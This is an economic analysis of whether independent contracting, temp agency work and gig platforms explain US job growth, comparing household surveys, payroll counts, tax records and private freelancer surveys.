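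About one in ten people who first reported working for an employer turned out to be an independent contractor on at least one of those jobs. When Abraham and colleagues reclassified them as contractors, the share of workers who were contractors on their main job nearly doubled, to about 15 percent. If the other three arrangements stayed at their 2017 levels, about 18 percent of workers would be in alternative work.

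Survey respondents can easily mistake a client for an employer. A bookkeeper who does one company's accounts every Tuesday and Thursday may well say that she works for that company, even if it treats her as a contractor and withholds no tax. Similarly, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cites research in which about half of people paid by temporary agencies named the place of their assignment when the monthly survey asked about their employer's industry.

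The supplement asks employees whether they were working as contractors, so it can identify contractors who told the monthly survey that they were employees, but it finds few of them. In 2023 it found 1.8 million, which was about 15 percent of its independent contractors and a little over 1 percent of all employees. Abraham and colleagues found that one in ten employees were contractors, although their figure also includes contracting in second jobs.

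Abraham and colleagues found that young workers, workers of colour, people with several jobs and people who worked few hours were miscoded most often, which is a reason to distrust the government's data on who contractors are. In the 2023 supplement, 11.5 percent of workers aged 55 and over were independent contractors, compared with 2.2 percent of those under 25. The rate was 7.9 percent for white workers and 5.4 percent for Black workers. Some of these gaps may come from differences in how people describe their work.

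But a higher level of contracting in one period doesn't show that contracting grew. The 94 percent figure depends on how much the share rose, and if the survey has always missed about half of all contractors, the 2005 share was too low as well. Doubling the number of contractors in both 2005 and 2017 raises alternative work's share of net job growth from 4.6 to 6.5 percent, and doing the same for 2005 and 2023 raises it from 7 to 14 percent. In both cases, regular jobs still account for more than 85 percent of the growth.

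The result changes a great deal if the survey got worse at finding alternative workers over time. For each 1 percent of the workforce that the 2017 round missed but the 2005 round would have caught, alternative work's share of net job growth from 2005 to 2017 rises by about 11 percentage points. In the extreme case, where the 2005 round found every contractor and the true contractor share in 2017 was 15 percent, alternative work would have supplied about 91 percent of net growth, close to the old headline figure.

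Abraham and colleagues' study could support the 94 percent figure only if almost all of the miscoding began after 2005, which is hard to believe. The supplement's questions about contracting, for both employees and the self-employed, were much the same in 2005 and 2017, and people misdescribed their jobs long before there were apps. A smaller increase in miscoding is plausible, since more people may now do contract work for a few hours a week, which surveys tend to miss. Abraham and colleagues probed people in only one period, so their study can't show whether miscoding increased. Tax records are a better test because they don't depend on how people describe their work.

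### Second jobs

Many people expected to find the growth of gig work in second jobs, which the survey first asked about in 2023. That year, 8.4 million people had more than one job. In their second jobs, 1.9 million were independent contractors, 348,000 were on call, 118,000 worked for temporary help agencies and 26,000 worked for contract firms. Together, these alternative arrangements made up about 29 percent of second jobs, nearly three times their share of main jobs.

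The bureau warns against adding these numbers to the totals for main jobs, since some people have an alternative arrangement in both jobs and the survey doesn't cover third jobs. The ceiling for alternative work of any kind is about 12 percent of workers, if nobody had an alternative arrangement in both jobs and everyone with three or more jobs had one in a job the survey skipped. The ceiling would be higher if people forget to mention small jobs altogether, as Katz and Krueger's experiment suggests. There is no earlier round to compare with, so we can't tell whether alternative second jobs have become more common.

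### App-based work

Survey questions can also overcount contractors, as the bureau's first attempt to count app workers shows. In 2017 it asked people whether they had found short jobs or tasks through a website or mobile app that also handled the payment, and about 3.3 percent of workers said yes. Many of them had ordinary jobs in which they used an app or website, so the bureau's staff reviewed the answers and recoded the ones that were clearly wrong. That left 1.0 percent of workers, or about 1.6 million people, so more than two-thirds of the original yes answers were mistakes.

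This also calls for some caution about the 15 percent, because Abraham and colleagues found their extra contractors by asking more questions. But they held focus groups first, and their questions were about a person's relationship with an employer rather than the use of an app.

For 2023 the bureau wrote new questions about platform work, on the advice of a National Academies panel. It left the answers out of its November 2024 release and said it would publish them later. *Understanding the Digital Platform Workforce in the US*, a paper based on a different survey, the Entrepreneurship in the Population Survey, reports that about 1.6 percent of adults had done platform work as their main job in the past week, and 4.4 percent had done some in the past six months.

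The supplement covers work in a single week, so it misses some people who do app work only occasionally. Someone who drives for Uber one weekend a month has about a one in four chance of having driven in that week. Kaplan, Walker and Narine tested a longer window for the bureau in late 2025 and reported the results in *Report on Cognitive Testing for the 2026 Contingent Worker Supplement* (2026). They interviewed 17 people and then surveyed 472 online, many of them recruited because they did gig or freelance work. Of the 243 online respondents who had done app work in the previous four weeks, 30 had done none in the last week, so a one-week question would have missed about one in eight. The share missed is probably larger among ordinary Americans who do app work, because so many of the participants did such work regularly.

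Kaplan and colleagues also found that when the interviewer gave five examples of app work, from driving to writing computer code, several of the 17 participants thought only those five counted. One said, "when you start listing, that's all you see." The online version therefore told people to include any paid work they got through an app or website, even if it wasn't on the list. After this change, participants mostly named the kinds of apps the researchers had expected, including some for training AI.

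### The rounds of 2025 and 2026

The bureau ran the survey again in May 2025 and added three questions about platforms, including whether the app sets the price or pay, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2024) had proposed. It planned to publish the results in 2026, according to its *Contingent Work Supplement (CWS) to the Current Population Survey (CPS)*. In July 2026, the bureau's archived series of *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* still ended with the 2024 release, and no results from the 2025 round appear to have come out since.

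For July 2026, the bureau planned a single set of 24 questions on platform work, about half of them new. They cover the past four weeks as well as the past week, and they also go to people without a job, so someone who delivered food three weeks ago and has done no work since will show up in the data. The new figures for app work will therefore not be directly comparable with those from 2023 or 2025. The questions on the four arrangements stay much the same.

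The bureau expects to publish the 2026 results in 2027. Until it does, its latest count of alternative work covers July 2023 and provides little evidence of how the spread of generative AI has affected work arrangements.

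## What tax records show

A firm that pays a contractor has to report the payment to the tax authorities, even if the contractor tells survey interviewers that she is an employee. These reports confirm that more Americans earned contract income after 2000, but most of that growth came from people who also had a regular job. In the decade covered by the 94 percent figure, people who earned their living mainly from self-employment and had some contract income made up only about a tenth of the growth in the workforce.

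### What the forms record

American employers report each employee's pay to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form W-2. In the years that the main studies cover, a business that paid a non-employee $600 or more in a year filed a Form 1099 instead and sent the worker a copy. Since 2011, companies that process card and app payments have used a separate version, the 1099-K, which the law required only for people with more than 200 transactions and more than $20,000 in a year.

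Workers with an unincorporated business report its receipts, expenses and profit on Schedule C of their personal tax returns. Those whose profit is more than about $400 also owe Social Security and Medicare tax, and file Schedule SE to pay it.

A person can have a Schedule C or a 1099 without the other. A house cleaner who works only for private households files Schedule C but gets no 1099. A designer who earns $900 from a firm and forgets to report it gets a 1099 but files no Schedule C. In 2016, only about half of the people with 1099s for contract work paid the self-employment tax.

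The tax forms cover a whole year, while the surveys ask about the main job in a single week. A hospital nurse who drives for Uber on a few weekends can count as a contractor in tax data, and so can someone who freelances for two weeks in March between jobs. We should therefore expect tax totals to be higher than survey totals even if both are accurate.

Tax records can test the 94 percent claim only for independent contractors, who made up about two-thirds of alternative workers in the 2017 survey. Agency temps, contract-firm guards and on-call substitute teachers are employees and get a W-2, so the forms don't distinguish them from other employees.

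### The gap between tax and household data

Katz and Krueger reported in their reanalysis that Schedule C filings rose from 12.9 percent of employment in 2000 to 16.6 percent in 2016. Over the same period, the share of workers who reported unincorporated self-employment in the monthly household survey fell from 7.5 to 6.3 percent. The Schedule C ratio is too high because it divides everyone who filed for a year by the number employed at one time. But this mismatch occurs every year, so it doesn't explain the rise.

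Side jobs, which the household figure leaves out, don't seem to be the whole explanation. Katz and Krueger cite an analysis of Social Security data by the economist Lawrence Mishel, in which the share of earners whose only income was from self-employment also rose, from 5.8 percent in 2000 to 6.8 percent in 2015. Some of those people may have earned very little all year, but they weren't supplementing a wage.

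Part of the decline in the household survey has little to do with contractors. Katz and Krueger cite research that found most of the fall came from business owners with employees, whom the supplement doesn't count as independent contractors.

In the *Journal of Labor Economics*, Abraham, Haltiwanger, Hou and others compared tax data with the household survey's annual questions on income. Some self-employment in the tax data was missing from the survey, and some appeared there as wage work. They could explain only a modest share of the growth in the gap between the two sources. Either the survey was missing more real work over time, or tax filings were becoming a poorer guide to how people worked.

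### Contract work as firms report it

Collins, Garin and colleagues (2019), in *Has the Gig Economy Replaced Traditional Jobs Over the Last Two Decades?*, used every US tax return from 2000 to 2016, along with the forms that firms filed about the same people. They defined the workforce as everyone with wages, self-employment income or contract pay in a year. They left out people who appeared in the records only on a 1099 form, because some of those forms may be errors. To find platform workers, they identified about 50 companies, such as ride-hailing firms, through which people sell their labour.

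The share of the workforce with contract income on a 1099 rose from 9.9 percent in 2000 to 11.8 percent in 2016. More than half of the increase came after 2013, and almost all of that part came from platforms. In 2016 about 1.9 million people, or 1 percent of the workforce, had platform income, up from almost none in 2012. Contract work outside the platforms was about as common in 2016 as in 2005.

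Few platform workers made a living from platform work. Of those whose main source of income Collins and colleagues could classify, about four in five earned more from wages than from self-employment. Fewer than half of all platform workers took in more than $2,500 in the year before expenses. Those who filed a Schedule C typically deducted around 60 percent of their receipts for expenses such as fuel and platform fees. Their real costs may be lower, because self-employed people have a reason to deduct as much as they can.

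Some people with contract income earned at least $15,000 in total, roughly a full year's pay at the federal minimum wage, and got most of it from self-employment. They made up 1.8 percent of the workforce in 2000, 2.0 percent in 2005 and 1.9 percent in 2016. If contract work had been replacing regular jobs, this share should have risen.

Most contractors did not have many clients. Just over a quarter of people with 1099s received them from more than one firm in 2016, while over 30 percent of wage earners had more than one employer during the year.

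The paper's counts also allow a direct test of the claim about net job growth. The tax workforce grew by 12.4 million people between 2005 and 2015.

| Group | Growth, 2005–2015 (millions) | Share of workforce growth |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with any contract income on a 1099 | 2.9 | 23% |
| Those who lived mainly from self-employment | 1.0 | 8% |
| The same, plus people whose only trace was a 1099 | 1.5 | 12% |

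*Calculated from the counts that Collins and colleagues published. The last row adds the extra people to the workforce as well.*

The second and third rows are closest to a count of main jobs. Both are higher than the government's survey implies, since the supplement found only 272,000 more independent contractors in 2017 than in 2005. If the survey missed the whole difference, alternative work's share of net job growth from 2005 to 2017 rises from 4.6 percent to between 10 and 13 percent. This comparison is rough because the end years differ and the tax records cover a full year, while the survey covers a single week. But it suggests that any decline in the survey's ability to find contractors was far too small for the 94 percent figure to be right.

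The 1099 count leaves out contractors who work for households, for cash, or for firms that don't file. It may also overstate growth, because filing has become cheaper and some firms may now issue forms they once skipped. A handyman who used to take cash and now finds customers through an app also shows up as a new contractor, although his work hasn't changed.

### New work or new reporting

Platform work doesn't explain the rise in self-employment on people's own tax returns. In 2016, 43 percent of platform workers filed neither Schedule C nor Schedule SE. Self-employment filings rose most between 2007 and 2014, before platform work was common, and that increase came from people with no 1099.

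Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2025), in *New Gig Work or Changes in Reporting?*, therefore asked whether people were working differently or only filling in their tax returns differently. They suspected tax credits were responsible. The Earned Income Tax Credit pays low-income working families an amount that at first grows with their earnings, then levels off and finally shrinks. While the credit is growing, a parent with one child receives 34 cents for each extra dollar earned, and the Child Tax Credit can add another 15 cents. After self-employment tax of about 15 cents and a further adjustment, the parent gains about 31 cents.

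A mother of one who earned $6,000 in wages and $1,000 from babysitting would increase her refund by about $310 if she reported the babysitting income. She would gain the same amount by reporting babysitting income she never earned. A worker without children would lose money by reporting the same $1,000, because the tax is larger than the credit. Parents with higher wages would also lose money.

Most of the growth in self-employment reporting was among parents who stood to gain a larger tax credit. Between 2000 and 2014, reporting rose steeply among people with children and wages below the point where the credit stops growing, and much less among everyone else. Contract income that firms reported for the same low-wage parents didn't rise similarly.

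But new parents might really take on more casual work. To separate changes in work from changes in reporting, the researchers compared parents whose first child was born just before New Year with those whose first child was born just after. A child born on 31 December counts toward the credit for the year that is ending, but a child born on 1 January doesn't. Parents can't predict the exact date, and by then they have already done the year's work, so any difference in the self-employment the two groups report must come from how they fill in their tax returns.

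As Garin, Jackson and Koustas (2022) describe it in an earlier version of the paper, this test compares births in roughly the two weeks on either side of midnight on New Year's Eve. It leaves out the few days closest to midnight, in case some parents or doctors chose the date. In the tax years 2011 to 2018, a December birth raised the share of parents reporting self-employment income by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 7.2 percent. The rise was 4.6 points, from a base of 10.8 percent, among parents with wages low enough to gain, and there was no effect among parents with higher wages. Parents of December and January babies had the same wages and the same chance of receiving a 1099, which is good evidence that they had worked the same amount.

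The effect grew from about 1 point among low-wage parents in 2000 to about 6 points in 2015. The credit had not become generous enough to explain this growth. The effect was larger in areas where many other parents reported earnings close to the amount that gives the largest refund, which suggests that people there understood the rules. It also grew within areas as that knowledge spread.

Some of the added income was false. Random IRS audits found almost nobody wrongly claiming self-employment income in 2001, but false claims later became more common among people who stood to gain from them. They account for only about a fifth of the growth in the reporting effect. The rest could be real babysitting or yard work that parents had always done and now had a reason to declare. In that case, the tax data became more accurate about how many people do casual work, but made it look as if such work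 was spreading when it wasn't.

How much of the rise in self-employment this explains depends on the method. The effect on new parents alone accounts for about a quarter of the growth from 2000 to 2014, but parents probably learn more about the credit in later years. When Garin and colleagues assumed that low-wage parents would otherwise have reported self-employment as often as similar workers without children, the share was over half, and "as much as 59 percent" by their highest estimate. Older people are more often self-employed, and adjusting for the ageing of the workforce as well raised the explained share to nearly three-quarters. By 2024, Garin and colleagues had dropped the 59 percent figure from the paper's abstract, and they called changes in reporting "a major driver" of the gap between what taxpayers and firms report.

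These estimates cover the rise of about 2 points in Schedule SE filings, not the larger rise in Schedule C filings. They leave some of the gap with the household survey unexplained, but they remove most of the reason to think that tax returns had revealed a large new class of self-employed workers.

After adjusting for tax credits, the tax data no longer show self-employment rising with unemployment, as it would if people who lost jobs started working for themselves. The raw data show a rise because falling wages move more families into the income range where declaring extra self-employment income pays, and more of them declare it. Firms' reports of contract work don't rise in recessions either.

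### The pandemic and after

Platform work took off again in 2020. Garin, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Platform Gig Work, 2012-2023*, extended the tax series to 2023 and followed more than 90 platforms. Their counts of people with a 1099 from a platform are:

| Year | 2012 | 2016 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of people | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

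The dip after 2016 comes from a change in tax reporting. Several large platforms had been sending a 1099-K to everyone, but in 2017 some of them began sending it only to people above the $20,000 threshold. The researchers used records from Massachusetts and Vermont, which kept a $600 threshold, to estimate that nearly 1 million platform workers a year were missing from the federal data. If the 2019 count was too low by that much, platform work at least doubled from 2019 to 2023, but it may not have tripled, as it appears to in the table.

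Nearly all the growth in platform work came from food and grocery delivery, and turnover was high. About 3.1 million people who had no platform income in 2020 had some in 2021, while 1.2 million left. People from industries where many workers claimed unemployment benefits in 2020 were more likely to start platform work, which suggests some of them were replacing lost pay. But platform work didn't shrink when the job market recovered.

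Most of the new workers took in less than $20,000 a year before expenses. But the number of platform workers who filed Schedule C and had at least $15,000 in profit from self-employment rose from about 108,000 in 2018 to 530,000 in 2023, when they were still about 0.3 percent of the workforce.

Meanwhile, the number of people who filed Schedule C with contract income from outside the platforms fell from about 13.7 million in 2018 to 12.1 million in 2023, and nearly all of the drop was among people with small profits. Although platform work jumped, contract work as a whole barely changed as a share of the workforce, from 11.2 percent in 2018, after correction for the missing forms, to 11.3 percent in 2023. (This revised series is lower than the one from 2019.)

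The share of these contractors who earned their living mainly from self-employment fell from 45 to 40 percent. By that measure, people who worked mainly as contractors fell from about 5 percent of the workforce to about 4.5 percent over five years, while total employment grew.

In the government's survey, by contrast, the share of independent contractors rose between 2017 and 2023. The two sources may differ because the growth was among people who serve households and so get no 1099. The number of people who filed as self-employed without a 1099 rose by about 3.3 million between 2018 and 2023. Some of that increase may be real and some may be a response to the tax credits that Congress temporarily expanded in 2021, but Garin and colleagues leave the question open.

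Schedule C filings alone don't capture much of the boom in platform work, because many of the new workers don't file the form. The share of platform workers who filed Schedule C or Schedule SE fell from about 70 percent in 2018 to 55 percent in 2023.

### Private surveys of freelancers

Companies that serve freelancers often publish far higher numbers. Gig Economy Data Hub's *How many gig workers are there?* puts the share of workers who do gig or other non-standard work at between 25 and 43 percent, based on surveys by Upwork, McKinsey and MBO Partners, which provides services to independent workers. These surveys usually include anyone who has done such work, even once or twice on top of a full-time job.

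The private surveys come much closer to the government's on full-time independent work. They put it at 10 to 13 percent of workers, though MBO Partners counts anyone who does more than 15 hours of independent work a week as full-time. So most of the disagreement is about side work. Informal side work is common. Katz and Krueger cite a survey in which about a quarter of adults did some informal paid work outside a main job in a month.

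Upwork's newest figure is harder to reconcile with other evidence. According to Upwork (2026), freelancers rose from 28 to 38 percent of skilled American knowledge workers in one year. The company surveyed 2,400 people in March and April 2026. It started with a representative sample of workers and kept only those who worked in skilled functions above the administrative level and earned more than a minimum. That leaves out most drivers, couriers and cleaners, so the figure is not a share of the whole workforce. It also means the boom in delivery apps can't explain the increase.

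The margin of error is 2 points, so chance doesn't explain it either. But the announcement doesn't specify what work counted as freelancing, or over what period. A consultant with ten clients and a salaried engineer who was paid for one weekend project might both qualify. Upwork also makes its money by connecting businesses with freelancers, so it benefits from the impression that freelancing is becoming normal.

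If skilled knowledge workers make up a third of the roughly 160 million employed Americans, the claimed 10-point increase would mean over 5 million new freelancers in a year. The platform boom added 3.7 million people to the tax count in four years. The jump could still be real if many employees took on small projects as AI changed their jobs. Tax data for 2026 don't exist yet, and even if they confirmed the increase, they might show mostly side income. Upwork also reports that 58 percent of full-time employees are considering freelancing, up from 36 percent, but many of them may never start.

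### One hundred workers, counted three ways

Suppose a town has 100 workers. Seven freelance for a living, five of them for firms and two for private households. Three are employees of temporary agencies or contract firms, or work on call. The other 90 have regular jobs. Of those 90, six earn enough on the side from firms or apps to get a 1099, and 15 do odd jobs for cash.

| Group | People | Main job last week is alternative work | Any 1099 income this year | Any freelance work this year |
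|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers for firms | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Freelancers for households | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Agency, on-call and contract-firm workers | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Employees with a 1099 from side work | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Employees with cash side work | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Employees with no side work | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **10** | **11** | **28** |

The share of workers in alternative work is 10 percent in government interviews about main jobs, 11 percent in tax records, and 28 percent in a private survey covering any freelancing. All three figures are correct, but the first two don't confirm each other, because only five of every 100 workers are counted in both.

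Suppose that the next year ten of the 69 employees with no side work spend a few weekends delivering food, and each earns $800. The tax count rises from 11 to 21 percent and the private survey's count from 28 to 38 percent, while the share of workers whose main job is alternative work stays at 10 percent. The town still has 100 employed people, so net job growth is zero.

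## Temporary agencies and contract firms

Tax records don't distinguish agency temps and contract-firm staff from other employees, but the government's payroll survey partly does. Each month the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 119,000 businesses and public agencies how many people they pay, and sorts the jobs by the industry of the employer that pays the wages. By that count, temporary help agencies had about 2.5 million jobs in October 2026, no more than in January 2000. Agency work grew very fast before 2000 and has since mostly risen and fallen with the economy.

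### Why firms buy labour instead of hiring

Suppose a warehouse needs 40 extra packers in November and December. It could recruit them itself and let them go in January. If it uses an agency, the agency finds the packers, pays their wages and payroll taxes, and bills the warehouse by the hour. For a packer who earns $20 an hour, the bill might be $28. The warehouse pays more per hour, but it can end the arrangement with a phone call. It can also watch the packers at work and offer the best ones permanent jobs.

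Benefits are another reason to contract out work. US tax law subsidises company pensions and health insurance but discourages plans that favour highly paid staff. A bank that wants a generous pension for its analysts may therefore have to extend it to its cleaners, unless a contractor employs them.

Some firms need a skill only occasionally. For example, a hospital might replace its records system once a decade. Employment services firms, most of them temporary agencies, employed about 136,000 computer and mathematical workers in 2018, twice as many as in 2010, at an average salary of about $88,000. But 1.6 million of the industry's 3.7 million jobs were in factory, transport and warehouse work.

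David Weil, an economist who ran the US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division under President Obama, focuses on pay in his book *The Fissured Workplace* (2014). Large companies once employed most of the people whose work went into their products, including guards and cooks. Weil argues that investors pressed these companies to concentrate on what they did best, so they handed the rest to contractors, agencies and franchisees but kept control of the results through detailed standards and close monitoring. A hotel guest may meet a receptionist, a cleaner and a waiter who work for three different companies, none of which is the hotel brand.

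In Weil's account, a profitable company finds it hard to pay its own cleaners the lowest wage the market allows, because employees compare their pay with their colleagues' and resent large gaps. Once the cleaners work for a contractor, the company no longer sets their wage but chooses among bids, which contractors win by keeping costs down.

### The cost of dismissal

American employers could traditionally dismiss workers at any time and for almost any reason, a doctrine called employment at will. State courts began to limit it in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1980, for example, Michigan's highest court held that if a company said it dismissed people only for just cause, that statement could bind it like a contract. Courts in 46 states eventually adopted some exception to the doctrine. A firm that uses agency workers runs less risk of a wrongful-dismissal lawsuit, because it can send a worker back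 to the agency without dismissing anyone.

David Autor measured how much this mattered in *Outsourcing at Will* (2003). Because courts changed the rules in different years, he could compare the growth of temporary help in states that had just adopted an exception and states that had not. Only the rulings on implied contracts, like Michigan's, had a clear effect. Agency employment in those states was not rising unusually fast before the rulings, so the growth of agencies is unlikely to have prompted them. Agency employment rose over the next few years and then stayed higher.

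Autor attributed about a fifth of the growth in temporary help between 1973 and 1995 to these rulings, and estimated that they added about 500,000 outsourced workers by 2000. Many of those workers would otherwise have been on the client firm's own payroll, so the rulings did not create 500,000 extra jobs. His result shows that legal changes can push work into agencies without new technology, but about four-fifths of the growth had other causes, which could include technology.

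### What outsourcing does to pay

A contractor's cleaners may earn less than a bank's cleaners because the bank hired more experienced people. Deborah Goldschmidt and Johannes Schmieder got around this problem in *The Rise of Domestic Outsourcing and the Evolution of the German Wage Structure* (2017) by following the same workers before and after their jobs were outsourced. They searched German social security records for groups of food, cleaning, security and logistics workers who left one employer together and reappeared at a business services firm, while the old employer stayed open. These workers had probably kept the same jobs under a new employer. Goldschmidt and Schmieder then compared their wages with those of similar workers whose jobs had not been outsourced.

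Wages in the outsourced jobs fell by roughly 10 to 15 percent relative to the others. Most of the loss seems to have been the extra pay that high-wage employers had given all their staff, including cleaners, which supports Weil's account. Goldschmidt and Schmieder also estimated that outsourcing in cleaning, security and logistics accounted for about 9 percent of the rise in German wage inequality since the 1980s. The effect in the United States may differ because German pay depends much more on collective agreements, which firms can escape by outsourcing.

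This is some of the best evidence for one part of Yang's argument, that the same work can become worse while unemployment stays low. But these people mostly moved into lasting jobs with an employer, not gig work.

### Long growth and sharp swings

Employment services, the industry that includes temporary agencies, grew from 1.2 million jobs in 1987 to 3.2 million in October 2026, according to FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Total payroll employment grew by a little over half over the same period. Temporary help employment alone more than doubled between 1990 and 2008.

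Agency jobs rise and fall much more than other jobs, as we would expect if firms use them to adjust headcount. They fell by 19 percent between July 2000 and December 2001, when all private employment fell by less than 2 percent. In the recession of 2007 to 2009 they fell by 34 percent, compared with 8 percent for all private jobs. By the end of 2018 they had grown by 1.3 million, or 75 percent, from their low point, compared with 19 percent for all private jobs. In the last three recessions before the pandemic, agency jobs began to fall 6 to 12 months before employment in general and recovered earlier.

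The payroll count also provides a check on the 94 percent figure. Between February 2005 and November 2015, temporary help gained roughly 420,000 jobs, less than 5 percent of the 9.1 million Katz and Krueger used for net job growth. Their online panel implied a gain of about 1.1 million agency workers over the same period. The payroll survey counts every job a person holds, while the panel counted only main jobs, but the difference is another sign that the panel overstated the growth of alternative work.

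The payroll survey also counts far more agency jobs than the household survey, probably in part because many temps tell interviewers that they work for the client.

### A new employer without a new job

When a bank transfers 30 cleaners to a cleaning company, the payroll survey shows finance losing 30 jobs and the "services to buildings and dwellings" industry gaining 30, while total employment doesn't change. The household survey may show no change, because if the company sends the cleaners to three banks every evening, they don't meet the single-customer test for contract-firm workers and still count as regular employees.

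In October 2026, building services had 2.3 million jobs and security services had 1.0 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Together, that is almost four times the 862,000 contract-firm workers of all kinds counted in the 2023 household survey. Some of the people in these jobs mow lawns for homeowners or work in the companies' own offices, but the survey probably counts many contract cleaners and guards as regular employees. So the steady share of alternative work in the survey does not prove that outsourcing has stopped spreading.

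Even so, outsourced cleaners and guards can't account for the 94 percent figure. Even if all 3.4 million of these jobs had left other payrolls since 2005 and the survey had counted every one as regular work, adding them to alternative work would raise its share of net job growth from 2005 to 2023 from 7 to about 22 percent. The true effect is much smaller because both industries were already large in 2005.

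Moving factory jobs to temp agencies can also look like automation. If a car plant replaces 50 of its own assemblers with agency temps, manufacturing loses 50 jobs in the payroll statistics, although the line has as many workers as before. Employment services firms had about 720,000 production workers in 2018, up from 490,000 in 2010. Most of them presumably worked in factories but were not counted in manufacturing. The increase of 230,000 is small next to the four million lost manufacturing jobs that Yang blamed on machines, so the use of temps explains only a little of the decline.

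### The rebound of 2026

Temporary agencies lost about 88,000 jobs between February and December 2025, then began to grow again. Noah Yosif, chief economist of the American Staffing Association, wrote in an August commentary for Fortune that temporary help had added the second-highest number of jobs that year out of more than 300 industries (Yosif 2026). He said it had grown every month, and that one in ten jobs created in 2026 had been temporary. The association represents staffing and recruiting firms, which benefit if temporary work looks like the future.

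His claim of growth in every month matched the figures available in August, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that temporary help had gained 3,400 jobs in July. The bureau later revised July to a loss of 10,000 and reported a loss of 5,600 for September. These figures come from the bureau's *Employment and Earnings Summary Table B*, which can also be used to check the "one in ten" claim.

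| Period in 2026 | Temporary help jobs added | All payroll jobs added | Temporary help as a share of net growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July, as known in August | 53,600 | 426,000 | 12.6% |
| January–July, after revision | 46,100 | 450,000 | 10.2% |
| January–October, as known in early November | 74,600 | 861,000 | 8.7% |
| January–February only, after revision | 20,500 | 4,000 | about 500% |

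*Shares calculated from the bureau's monthly changes.*

"One in ten" was about right, though slightly low for the months Yosif had. It is a share of net growth, not of all the jobs employers created. His ranking may still hold for January to July, but the result depends heavily on the dates. Over the twelve months to October, temporary help gained about 74,000 jobs and came fifth among the detailed industries in the bureau's main table, behind individual and family services, hospitals, nonresidential building trades and home health care.

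From December 2025 to October 2026, temporary help employment grew by 3 percent, while total payrolls grew by about half a percent. But the industry is so small that its share of all payroll jobs rose only from 1.55 to 1.59 percent. It accounted for nearly a tenth of net job growth because total growth was so low. If payrolls had grown by 200,000 a month, the same 74,600 temporary jobs would have been under 4 percent of net growth.

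Job losses in other industries also raise temporary help's share of net growth. The information industry and financial activities together shed about 209,000 jobs from January to October. If their employment had held steady, temporary help would have supplied 7 percent of net growth instead of 8.7 percent, with the same gain in temp jobs. The bureau later cut September's total gain from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000 (Sellers, 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). If the figures for temporary help stayed the same, the smaller total raised its share for the ten months to 9.5 percent.

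Yosif attributes the rebound to changes in what employers and workers want. He says employers facing higher costs and an uncertain economy hire for projects to avoid overhiring again, and young people like to avoid depending on one employer. The claim about employers is plausible, and firms have long used agencies for this reason. His evidence about young people is weaker. He notes that workers under 24 were four times as likely as prime-age workers to hold contingent jobs in 2023, but contingent jobs include summer jobs that employers fill directly, and a figure from 2023 isn't evidence of a change in taste by 2026. He also cites a survey by his association in which 40 percent of temporary workers were aged 18 to 29, but we can't tell from their age whether they would have preferred a permanent job. Most of the agency temps in Katz and Krueger's very small sample would have preferred one.

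The rebound may also be the usual early stage of a recovery. Agencies normally start hiring before other employers. By October 2026 they had still not regained all the jobs they lost in 2025, and they had roughly half a million fewer than at the end of 2018. In an ordinary recovery, permanent hiring should pick up next and the agencies' share of job growth should fall. If agency jobs instead keep growing for several years while permanent hiring stays flat, the evidence for Yosif's view will be much stronger.

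The economist Guy Berger, in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (2026), treats November's payroll loss of 6,000 as ordinary monthly noise. He expects low employment growth and falling unemployment to continue into at least early 2027, and suggests that a loss of 6,000 might count as a strong report in a few years. If he is right, claims like "one in ten" or "94 percent" will become easier to produce, because net growth will be small.

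## Ride-hailing and delivery platforms

An agency that sends packers to a warehouse chooses them, pays them by the hour and bills the client. A platform company such as Uber, which connects passengers with drivers, or DoorDash, which connects restaurants with couriers, lets people decide when to work and pays them by the task. Most people probably picture an Uber driver when they hear that new jobs are gig jobs. But only 0.5 percent of US workers, some 750,000 people, found customers online in late 2015. Even if none of them would otherwise have had a job, they would have made up only 8 percent of net job growth over the previous decade. Platforms have grown a lot since then, and their drivers now face competition from driverless cars.

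### How a platform organises work

To drive for Uber, a person uploads a driving licence and insurance papers, passes a background check and can then start. There is no interview, and most cities have no limit on the number of drivers. When a passenger asks for a ride, the company's software offers the trip to a nearby driver, who has a few seconds to accept it. The company sets the fare and the driver's pay and keeps the difference. When there are too few drivers, it raises the fare to attract more. Passengers rate drivers after the trip, and the company can remove drivers with low ratings from the app. Delivery apps work similarly, except that tips make up more of the pay and the restaurant usually gives the platform a share of the bill.

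Drivers pay for the car, the fuel and the phone, and they generally earn nothing while they wait for a request, so it costs the company little when too many people log on. The same number of trips gets divided among more drivers, and each spends more time waiting.

In 2014 Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, argued that more drivers would mean shorter pick-ups and more trips per hour, so fares could fall without cutting drivers' income (Planetizen, *Uber Drivers Are Helping the Company Kill Their Own Jobs*). Jonathan Hall, John Horton and Daniel Knoepfle tested a similar claim in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), using fare changes that Uber made at different times in different US cities. After a fare increase, drivers at first earned more per hour. Then they worked longer hours while passengers took fewer rides, and within about eight weeks hourly earnings had returned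 to their earlier level.

That partly supports Kalanick, since hourly income in the long run seems to depend little on the fare. But at lower fares a driver has to make more trips to earn the same amount, and each trip uses fuel and wears out the car. The result also suggests that raising the price of a trip would do little to raise drivers' hourly income in the long run. NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026) summarizes research on a similar policy in Seattle, which set a minimum payment for each delivery. Couriers' base pay went up, but they received less in tips and completed fewer deliveries, so their monthly earnings hardly changed.

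### How many people do it

The available counts differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they cover different periods and places.

| Source | Period covered | Who counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND-Princeton survey | One week, late 2015 | US workers who found customers through an online intermediary | 0.5% of workers |
| Contingent Work Supplement | One week, May 2017 | US workers who got short jobs through an app or website that handled payment | 1.0% of workers |
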